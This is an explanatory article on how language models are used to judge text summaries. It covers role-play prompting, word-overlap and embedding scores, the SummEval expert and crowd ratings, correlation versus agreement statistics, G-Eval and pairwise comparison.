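# Language models as judges of summaries: role-play prompting and its limits

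## How a language model comes to judge a summary

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main points. Developers of these programs need to know how good the summaries are, but people are slow to read thousands of them, so many developers use a language model instead. They give the model the article, one or more summaries, and a prompt (a written instruction) to score the summaries or choose between them. Researchers call a model used in this way a judge.

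*Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 judges two summaries of a CNN article. The article reports that the actor Amber Heard is giving her first interview since the defamation trial between her and her former husband, Johnny Depp. The shorter summary says that Heard talks to NBC's Savannah Guthrie about the trial, quotes her briefly and names the days of the broadcast. The longer one omits the days, quotes Heard at more length and adds that she understands why the jury found Depp liable for defamation. GPT-3 chose the longer summary when prompted to act as a critic, for its fluent writing and attractive wording, and when prompted to act as a news author, for being closer to the article. When prompted to act as a fan of Depp, it chose the shorter one.

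The model's choice of the longer summary under the news-author prompt is odd, because that prompt was the one that told it to check the summary against the article. The jury in that trial had found mostly for Depp, so the longer summary comes close to misleading its reader. A model acting as a judge can give a sensible-sounding reason for a choice that a careful editor would have questioned.

### Why there is no answer key

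Two competent editors would write different summaries of the Heard story, and both could be good. Readers also want different things. In Wu and colleagues' example of a sports report about a famous athlete, casual fans want the player's statistics and a comparison with other players, while die-hard fans want a deeper analysis of the statistics. Ordinary readers like a summary to be short and easy to read, and journalists look at its structure and choice of words. A summary can therefore get a low score because it is bad, or only because it suits a different reader.

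The older way around this problem is to measure how close the machine's summary comes to one written by a person, called the reference summary. This is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but the result depends on the reference, and references can be poor. CNN/DailyMail, the standard collection of news articles for this work, comes with bullet points that people wrote for each story, and researchers join these into a paragraph to make the reference. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news.

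### Counting words and comparing meanings

The best-known measure of closeness comes from *ROUGE* (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a 2004 software package. It counts the words, word pairs and longer sequences that a machine's summary shares with human-written ones. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, is the share of the words in the human-written summary that also appear in the machine's. BLEU, the usual score in machine translation, divides the number of matches by the length of the machine's text instead of the human's, and lowers the score of very short texts.

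An example from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, is enough to break both. Let the reference be "people like foreign cars". A good paraphrase is "consumers prefer imported cars", which has one word in common with the reference and so recovers one word of four:

$$\frac{1}{4} = 0.25$$

The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" is about something else, but it contains both "people" and "like":

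$$\frac{2}{4} = 0.50$$

The wrong sentence gets twice the score of the right one. Dividing by the length of the machine's text, as BLEU does, gives 0.40 against 0.25, so the wrong sentence still scores higher. Matching two-word sequences gives a worse result, because the paraphrase shares none of the reference's three and the wrong sentence shares "people like". Zhang and colleagues note that METEOR, which also counts matching word stems and listed synonyms, fails on the same example.

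Their own score, BERTScore, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network called BERT turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, an embedding, which depends on the words around it. Tokens with similar uses get similar lists. For each of the $m$ tokens in the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the machine's text, and then averages these best similarities. With $s(a_i, b_j)$ for the similarity between token $a_i$ of the reference and token $b_j$ of the machine's text:

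$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s(a_i, b_j)$$

This is the recall, $R$. Running the same calculation from the machine's text towards the reference gives the precision, $P$, and the final score is $2PR/(P+R)$. "Imported" can now be credited as a match for "foreign". But the score still measures closeness to a reference, so the reference's faults affect it. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on translations and image captions, which have a much narrower range of acceptable answers than a summary of a whole article.

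### Four qualities and two ways of asking

A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with a summary. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked people to score four qualities separately, and most later work on judges has kept the same four. Coherence means that the sentences build on one another across the whole summary instead of just listing related facts. Consistency, which other authors call faithfulness, means that the source article supports everything in the summary. Fluency means that each sentence is free of grammatical and formatting errors. Relevance means that the summary contains the important content of the article and leaves out the rest.

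A summary can score well on one of these qualities and badly on another. Several systems summarised a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. One wrote that the entire incident "was caught on a manhole cover", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Experts gave that summary 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another system wrote that the incident was caught on "camera camera camera", and the experts gave its summary 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

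A human or machine judge can rate each summary with a score, or look at two summaries and pick the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Wu and colleagues chose comparisons because, they argue, language models do not score fairly and consistently from one article to the next. But a comparison only shows which summary is better, so a developer cannot tell from the result whether both were bad. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly. Sixteen summaries of one article need 16 ratings but make 120 pairs.

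### The SummEval ratings

Testing a judge requires summaries that people have already rated, and the usual choice is the collection that Fabbri and colleagues released. Sixteen summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities. The experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation, and the crowdworkers came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Raters saw each article next to five summaries at a time, one of which was always the reference summary.

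In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, this time seeing the scores their colleagues had given. The crowdworkers rated only once. The published data keep the two groups' ratings separate, which is important because their averages hardly correlate.

The summaries come from older systems, published between 2017 and 2019, many of which copied heavily from the article. The experts rated most of those systems above 4.6 for consistency, which leaves little room to distinguish between the more consistent ones. Researchers still use the collection. For example, Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, ran a family of judges over all 1,600 summaries.

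Experts gave the reference summaries an average coherence rating of 3.26, lower than the 4.16 they gave summaries made by copying the first three sentences of each article.

The automatic scores did not match the experts' ratings much better. Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems by each automatic score and by the experts' ratings, then compared the two orders using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a tau of 0.60, which means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. For coherence, ROUGE-1 reached 0.25, so it put about five in eight pairs of systems in the experts' order, compared with four in eight by chance. BERTScore reached 0.21.

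For consistency, BERTScore's combined score reached only 0.04, although its recall component alone reached 0.66. The average length of the passages that a system copied word for word from the article reached 0.65, better than nearly every purpose-built score. Copied sentences are usually faithful to their source, so with systems like these a measure of copying could appear to measure consistency. The same may not hold for a modern system that rewrites everything in its own words.

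### Correlation, error and agreement

Most reports on model judges give their results as a correlation with human ratings, and a high correlation is easy to misread. As an invented example, suppose a panel of people and a model judge each rate five summaries from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Panel's mean rating | Judge's rating | Judge minus panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
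| C | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| D | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Pearson correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when one set goes up or down with the other. Write $u_i$ for the panel's rating of summary $i$ minus the panel's average rating, and $v_i$ for the judge's rating minus the judge's average:

$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}$$

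The correlation $r$ ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well judges match people, counts 0.80 and above as very strong, 0.60 to 0.79 as strong and 0.30 to 0.59 as moderate. In the table $r$ is exactly 1, because the formula subtracts each rater's own average before comparing the marks, which removes the effect of the judge's low marking.

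Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to each score's rank instead of the score itself. It is also 1 here. The two differ when the order is right but the spacing is uneven. If the judge had given summary A 4.5 instead of 3.0, Spearman would stay at 1 and Pearson would drop to 0.94.

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the scores. Every difference in the table is 2 points, so the error is 2, half the width of a scale from 1 to 5. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Some authors prefer the mean absolute error, which averages the size of the misses without squaring them, or the signed bias, which keeps the plus and minus signs and so shows whether a judge is always harsh or always generous. The signed bias here is −2.

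Krippendorff's alpha asks whether raters agree on the actual scores, and by how much they beat chance. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the formula

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters on the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if raters handed out their scores at random. For ratings like these, disagreement means squared difference. The panel and the judge differ by 2 on every summary, so $D_o$ is 4. Two scores drawn at random from the ten in the table have an average squared difference of 3.33, which is $D_e$. Alpha is then 1 − 4/3.33, or −0.20. So the same ten numbers give a perfect correlation and an agreement worse than chance.

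Whether this matters depends on how the ratings are used. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against using correlation to measure agreement at all, but they also distinguish cases where only the ranking matters from those where the score itself matters. A developer who wants to know which of five summaries is best can use the judge in the table. A newsroom that publishes every summary rated 4 or higher would publish three of the five if it used the panel's ratings, but none if it used the judge's.

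Real judges make this kind of error too, though they often score too high. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared human ratings with those of two small models. LLaMA-3-8B's scores differed from the human scores by 27.7 points on average and were 23.0 points too high overall. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 18.6 and 9.5. Both models also ranked summaries poorly, and their Pearson correlations with the human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34. They correlated better with each other, at 0.53, which is a good reason not to use one model to check another's scores.

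*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) comes closer to the pattern in the table. A judge and a human rater both scored computer code before and after a language model tidied it up. Their rankings matched well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large on the judge's scores as on the human's. A developer who looked only at the rankings would have missed this difference. The study had only one rater and twenty pairs of code samples, which is too little data to settle who was right.

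Alpha is also the usual measure of agreement among human raters. Marzi and colleagues give the customary thresholds as 0.80 for satisfactory agreement and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, with anything lower counting as poor. SummEval's crowdworkers reached 0.49, while its experts started at 0.41 and reached 0.71 after a second round. Some of that gain must come from correcting plain mistakes, but some may come from experts moving towards scores they could now see, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers test judges against these expert ratings, whose agreement is only just above the threshold for tentative conclusions.

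### What a role adds

A language model can judge summaries without being given a role. Wu and colleagues also tried GPT-3 with a plain prompt to pick the better text, and on SummEval its choices had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings, slightly above METEOR's 0.47. Role-play prompting adds a few lines that describe the judge, such as a critic who checks for clear sentences or a fan of one of the people in the story. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, that this takes no further training because the description goes into the prompt. Developers can run several roles on the same pair of summaries and count the votes.

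One claim about role-play prompting is that giving a model a set of roles brings its verdict closer to a human panel's ratings than a plain prompt does. A correlation can test this. A stronger claim is that each role stands in for the people it describes, and Wu and colleagues write of simulating the "psychology and behavior" of an article's readers. Closer agreement with a panel's ratings is not evidence for this stronger claim, because the panels in their tests were ordinary annotators, and no one asked the people described by the roles, such as fans of Johnny Depp, which summary they preferred.

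## Deciding whose judgement the judge should match

Newspaper editors and fans of Johnny Depp would probably disagree about which summary of the Heard interview is better. A judge can't match both groups where they disagree, so its developer has to decide whose opinion counts before measuring agreement.

### Four meanings of "user preference"

Developers often say that a judge should match user preference, which can mean one person's choice, the spread of opinion in a group, the group's average, or a standard that experts set. Each meaning requires a different output from the judge and a different test.

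| Meaning | What the judge has to produce | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | The summary this person would pick | Compare with choices by the same person that the developer held back |
| A group's spread of opinion | The share of the group that would give each rating | Compare the predicted shares with the real ones |
| A group's average | One score | Measure the correlation with the average and the size of the misses |
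| An expert standard | The score a qualified rater would give after checking the text | Compare with experts' ratings on each quality |

Suppose five readers rate a summary 5 and another five rate it 1. A judge that outputs 3 matches the average but is two points off for every reader. To match the spread of ratings, it would have to predict an even split between 1 and 5. Three experts might give the summary a 4 because it is accurate and well written, regardless of what the readers liked or disliked about it.

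*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Some statistical methods assume that each item has one true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong, and aim to recover that label. Other work aims to match the mix of labels that people gave. Success at one of these tasks is not evidence of success at the other.

### One judge and two panels

SummEval's experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries, so its data can show how much a judge's apparent quality depends on whose ratings it is compared with. Narayanan had one judge, the openly available 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Instruct, score every summary, then correlated its scores separately with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average. For comparison, Narayanan also measured how well the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' average, and how well one crowdworker predicted the other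 four.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would call this judge moderately good if they had only the expert ratings, but would call the same scores useless if they had only the crowd ratings.

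Narayanan tested whether the judge was too weak to see what the crowdworkers saw by comparing six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, with a dip at 3 billion, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.019 and 0.053 at every size. The experts predicted the crowd no better than the largest judge did, so a model that judged exactly as the experts do would also fail to match the crowd.

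### What the two panels' ratings depend on

Researchers mostly use SummEval to test automatic scores and judges, often by checking whether these rank the 16 summarisation systems in the same order as people do. Human ratings can serve as the standard for that test only if they differ from one system to another. Narayanan measured this with eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a grouping accounts for:

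$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the panel's average rating of summary $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all summaries, and $\bar{x}_g$ is the average of the $n_g$ summaries in group $g$. If all of a system's summaries got the same rating, and different systems got different ratings, grouping by system would give 1. Random ratings give slightly more than 0, because group averages differ by chance. Narayanan estimated this chance value by shuffling and got 0.009 for the 16 systems and 0.062 for the 100 articles.

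The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, the same as when ratings are shuffled. The article being summarised accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, well above chance. Because their ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on the system, a developer could not use them to rank the systems.

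The crowd's ratings vary more by article than by system, and only in that sense do they vary mainly by article, as Narayanan describes them. More than four fifths of the variation is explained by neither. The article also influenced the experts' ratings, accounting for 23% of the variation in their relevance scores, compared with 15% in the crowd's.

### Noise, halo effects and length

Carelessness doesn't explain the crowd's results, because careless raters don't agree with one another and these crowdworkers did. Each crowdworker's ratings predicted those of the other four at above 0.61 on every quality. On relevance, the crowd was slightly more consistent than the experts, at 0.613 against 0.595.

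Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a summary spreads to all four scores. Narayanan found some sign of it. The crowdworkers' scores for different qualities correlated at 0.54 on average, compared with 0.44 for the experts. But if the crowdworkers had been rating only overall quality, their overall scores should have followed the experts', and the correlation between the two was only 0.07.

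Length does not explain the crowd's ratings either, since its correlation with them was below 0.09 on every quality. The judge's scores did rise with length, but this explains little of how the judge told systems apart. After Narayanan removed the effect of length, the share of variation in the judge's scores that systems accounted for fell only from 0.395 to 0.369.

Narayanan estimates that random differences between raters make up only about 17% of the variation in the crowd's averages. Articles and systems together account for roughly another 15%. The five crowdworkers therefore agreed on something about individual summaries that was not reflected in the experts' or the judge's ratings, and it is hard to think what that could be.

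A mix-up in the data could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still differ between articles, but the links with systems, length and the experts' opinions would mostly disappear. Narayanan checked the data by recomputing Krippendorff's alpha, but this would not reveal the error, because alpha stays the same whichever summary a set of ratings is attached to. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about theories of what crowdworkers value.

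### How far the result extends

The two panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round. Narayanan therefore can't say whether expertise or this difference in procedure caused the split, and warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The experiment covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Narayanan examined 13 collections in search of other datasets, but only SummEval had what the full test needed. Many of the others had merged their raters or never had two groups rate the same items.

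Other models show a similar split. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on SummEval. Against the experts' median ratings, the two models had an alpha between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. The correlations among their scores for the four qualities were also closer to the experts' pattern than to the crowd's. *Rating Roulette* (2025) likewise found that the crowd's ratings differed from those of both experts and model judges.

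Fluency was the exception, with alphas of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, both worse than chance. Haldar and colleagues suspect their prompt was the cause, because it told the models to look for formatting problems and SummEval had put the summaries entirely in lower case. Alpha also penalises low marking, so the models may have ranked the summaries better than these figures suggest.

Judges sometimes agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, though. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a collection of paired answers from six models, in which two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair. Three judges from the Qwen and Gemma families all agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than the one in SummEval, where agreement was higher with the experts. The experts also differed, since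 SummEval's knew about summarisation and MultiPref's knew about the subject of the answers.

Jha also looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two panels chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but they ranked the six models in the same order because the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. A developer who uses a judge to choose between individual summaries can't rely on the differences cancelling out.

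### Disagreement as error and as information

When raters disagree, a developer can treat the differences as mistakes and average them away. If each rater's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ raters is off by only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

provided their mistakes are independent. Five raters who are each typically one point out would have an average that is typically 0.45 points out. A misunderstanding that all five share doesn't shrink, however many more people join them. This is why hiring extra crowdworkers would not have brought SummEval's crowd closer to its experts.

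Some disagreements plainly reflect mistakes. The crowdworkers gave the Buckingham Palace summary with the nonsensical "manhole cover" sentence 3.4 for both consistency and fluency, while the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency. The crowdworkers also gave the summary that repeated the word "camera" similar scores for consistency (3.2) and fluency (2.8), although the experts had found nothing wrong with its facts. Researchers often let the experts decide. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which tests a way of finding mislabelled data, treats SummEval's crowd ratings as the original labels and its expert ratings as the standard for checking them. But it doesn't claim to have found errors in SummEval, because the collection has no single correct label for each summary.

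Other disagreements arise because people want different things or can reasonably read the instructions in more than one way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in human preference datasets into ten types. Most came from causes such as vague tasks or differing tastes in answer style, rather than from simple noise. The average of such ratings may not match any rater's judgement.

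*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also supports this reading. When 13 models labelled texts that people had also labelled, the models disagreed with people mostly on the texts where people disagreed with each other. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the labelling instructions. That is plausible, but people and models could also both make mistakes on a difficult text that has one right answer.

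The better treatment depends on the quality being judged. A rater can usually look up whether an article supports a claim, so most disagreement about consistency is probably error. Relevance depends on what the reader wants to know, and two careful readers can want different things. The experts' ratings fit this distinction, as *Rating Roulette* reports agreement of 0.80 for consistency and only 0.40 for relevance. A developer could reasonably average the consistency ratings and keep the relevance ratings separate for each kind of reader. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also warns that averaging everything can make a judge appear to match or surpass people when the people disagree.

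### When one rater could defend two answers

A single rater may also find more than one rating reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Rating forms usually allow only one answer (a "forced choice"). The researchers propose asking raters to mark every answer they could defend (a "response set").

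Suppose raters have to say whether a summary is relevant, yes or no. In an invented example, 40% would defend only "yes", 30% would defend only "no", and 30% would defend either. If the undecided raters split evenly when forced to choose, the result is

$$0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55$$

or 55% for "yes". A panel with no undecided raters, in which 55% firmly say "yes" and 45% firmly say "no", gives the same figure. But in the first panel 70% could accept "yes", and in the second only 55% could. A newsroom that publishes a summary when at least 60% of raters could accept it as relevant would publish in one case and not the other. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, unless the form tells raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

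This affects the choice of judge because models differ in how they answer when unsure. A judge might find exactly the same answers defensible as the people do, but always pick "no" when in doubt. Its forced choices would then show 40% for "yes", making it look wrong. On SummEval's fluency ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked as the best judge by one common measure of agreement, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet better estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

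Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. But they had real response sets only from the models. For people, they had existing forced choices and tried a range of assumptions about which other answers those people would have accepted. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be, and a developer would need to ask real raters to measure it for a given task.

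Their first remedy, which takes little effort, is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and state exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. A developer who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample. In their tests, a sample of 100 items worked nearly as well as complete data.

### What to write down before writing a prompt

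Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, argued that no summary suits every purpose. What a summary should be like depends on its purpose, so evaluation has to start with the situation in which people will use it, who they are and what they will use it for. *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) observes that summarisation research still often overlooks purpose.

A developer should therefore write down who the reader is, what the summary is for and which quality the judge is to rate. The developer should identify the reader first, because that determines who should be on the panel. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that an "expert" in research on news summaries is usually someone with experience of summarisation or language technology. Such a person can spot a false claim or a badly structured paragraph, but has no special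 knowledge of what a lawyer or a football fan needs from a story. A list of attributes such as age and gender does not settle what the reader needs either.

What makes a summary good for a given reader also depends on why they are reading it. A die-hard fan deciding whether to open a sports report needs to know what the report covers, and may be annoyed to learn the final score. A fan who missed the match and won't read the report needs the score most. Both could call their standard "relevance", and a panel that doesn't know which fan it is rating for may disagree about a summary that omits the score.

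## Setting up a judge without a role

To test whether a role improves a judge, a developer needs to compare that judge with one that gets the same articles, summaries and instructions but no role. Different instructions can spoil this comparison. In the Heard example, the news-author prompt also told GPT-3 to check the summary against the article. If that prompt had matched a panel better, the improvement might have come from this instruction, which works just as well in a prompt without a role.

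### G-Eval, step by step

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) described a plain judge that rates one summary on one quality at a time. Many later studies use it as a starting point.

1. The developer writes a short introduction to the task and a definition of the quality, such as coherence.
2. The developer adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes its own instructions, before it has seen any article. In this case, it wrote that the rater should find the article's main topic and key points, check that the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and then give a score from 1 to 5.
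3. The developer puts the introduction, the definition and the generated steps in front of an article and a summary. The prompt ends with a form that names the quality and leaves a space for the score.
4. A program reads how probable the model considers each possible score, and computes an average weighted by these probabilities.

With $s_i$ for each possible rating and $p(s_i)$ for its probability, the final score is

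$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.3 to a rating of 5:

$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.2$$

A model that printed its most likely rating would give this summary a 4. Liu and colleagues wanted fractional scores because models often give most summaries the same rating, such as 3, and write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many summaries tie. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so they had it rate each summary 20 times and used each rating's share of the answers as its probability. For example, two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s would also give 4.2.

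In 2023 this method reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with SummEval's human ratings. The best earlier method in the comparison, UniEval, reached 0.474, and ROUGE-1 reached 0.192. The separate figures for the four qualities average 0.54, slightly more than the published average of 0.514. These correlations are for individual summaries, so they can't be compared with Fabbri and colleagues' figures for whole systems.

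Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The average was 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.502 without the probabilities. Removing the description from the prompt lowered the average more, to 0.479.

The generated steps are optional. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, repeated the test on SummEval with a version of ChatGPT. The steps improved the model's Pearson correlation with human ratings on coherence, consistency and relevance, but lowered it on fluency, from 0.36 to 0.32. On a collection of chat responses, they made little difference to the correlation for three qualities and lowered it for the fourth. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often just paraphrase the definition the developer already wrote.

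### Which model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured how much a judge's results depend on the model, the rating scale and the amount of detail in the prompt. They used four scales, three levels of prompt detail and ten reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. None of the three tasks involved summaries. The judges rated how positive sentences were in one task and how toxic they were in another, with more than 500 sentences in each. In the third, they checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers.

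Most of these judges did well. A judge's average rating typically differed from the human average by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer checks were 96.5% accurate. The accuracy figure is a little too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed.

The table gives the average change in a judge's signed bias when only one setting changed, in points on the 1 to 7 scale.

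| Setting changed | Change in bias, sentiment | Change in bias, toxicity | Pairs of set-ups with opposite bias (sentiment, toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 83%, 83% |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 40%, 53% |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 38%, 45% |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model was the largest source of variance. Its effect is clearest in the direction of the errors. In 83% of the pairs of set-ups that differed only in the model, one judge rated too high and the other too low. In the answer checks, nearly all set-ups agreed on 124 answers. On these, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. But on toxicity, the scale had a larger average effect than the model.

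No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of scale and prompt for toxicity, and ninth in two others. A developer who changes the prompt therefore can't rely on someone else's ranking to pick a model. Paying for more reasoning may not help either, since setting the models to reason less had no effect on their accuracy or leniency in the answer checks.

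Newer releases of a model aren't reliably better judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four datasets, and no release was significantly better than the one before it. They also tested Qwen3 at four sizes. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on one difficult set of comparisons, but further increases, up to 32 billion, brought smaller and less regular gains. The best judge differed across datasets.

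### Ratings or comparisons

The common way of testing pairwise judges comes from work on chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used two sources of human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. For these, 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two models' answers was better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In both cases, the judge had to predict the vote.

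Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question and two answers, and let it choose one or declare a tie. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they asked twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. On the first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed with the order, which removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With these included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

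It would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 was a better judge than the people. Suppose that 90% of people prefer the same answer on every question. Two people picked at random would agree with a probability of

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

but a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with 90% of them. GPT-4 could have beaten the human figure just by having ordinary tastes. Its agreement with people also depended on how different the two models were. It was about 70% when they were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better.

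Pairwise judges did worse on later tests. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a more difficult set of comparisons, the newer GPT-4o scored only 56.57% overall with a widely used judging prompt. Yang and colleagues' best judge in 2026 matched 74.2% of a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, although they counted agreement differently from Zheng and colleagues. MT-Bench has also become too easy to separate good models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro rated ten models on it and gave them an average score of 9.58 out of 10.

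Comparisons can also make a small difference look like a large one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models rated pairs of good answers separately, and the average ratings were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, but the same models usually picked a winner when they saw the answers together. This may not matter to a developer who only needs to choose one of two summaries, but one who wants to know whether a new summarisation system is worth paying for should look at ratings too.

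Whether a judge does better comparing two answers directly or scoring them separately also depends on the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one. GPT-4o got 90.5% right when it compared the answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The three smaller models often did better with separate scores.

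### Criteria, scale and examples

A longer description of the criteria can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answer checks, the shortest prompt just stated the task, while the longest had detailed instructions, a reasoning procedure and several examples. Accuracy hardly differed, but leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that were wrong answers it passed, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. An average judge made about 21 mistakes on the 600 answers, so about 17 of them would be wrong answers passed with the shortest prompt, and about 11 with the longest.

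Giving a judge a role makes the prompt longer and usually adds hints about what to look for, so the judge might become stricter for reasons unrelated to the persona. The plain prompt it is compared with should therefore contain the same criteria in the same detail.

The choice of scale produced the largest single shift in the study, 0.93 points of bias on the toxicity ratings, mostly because of a scale running from −3 to 3. Judges using that scale rated sentences as too toxic, probably because zero looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence when the correct score is −3. The other three scales differed by only 0.07 points on average. More detailed prompts that explained the scores also reduced this bias.

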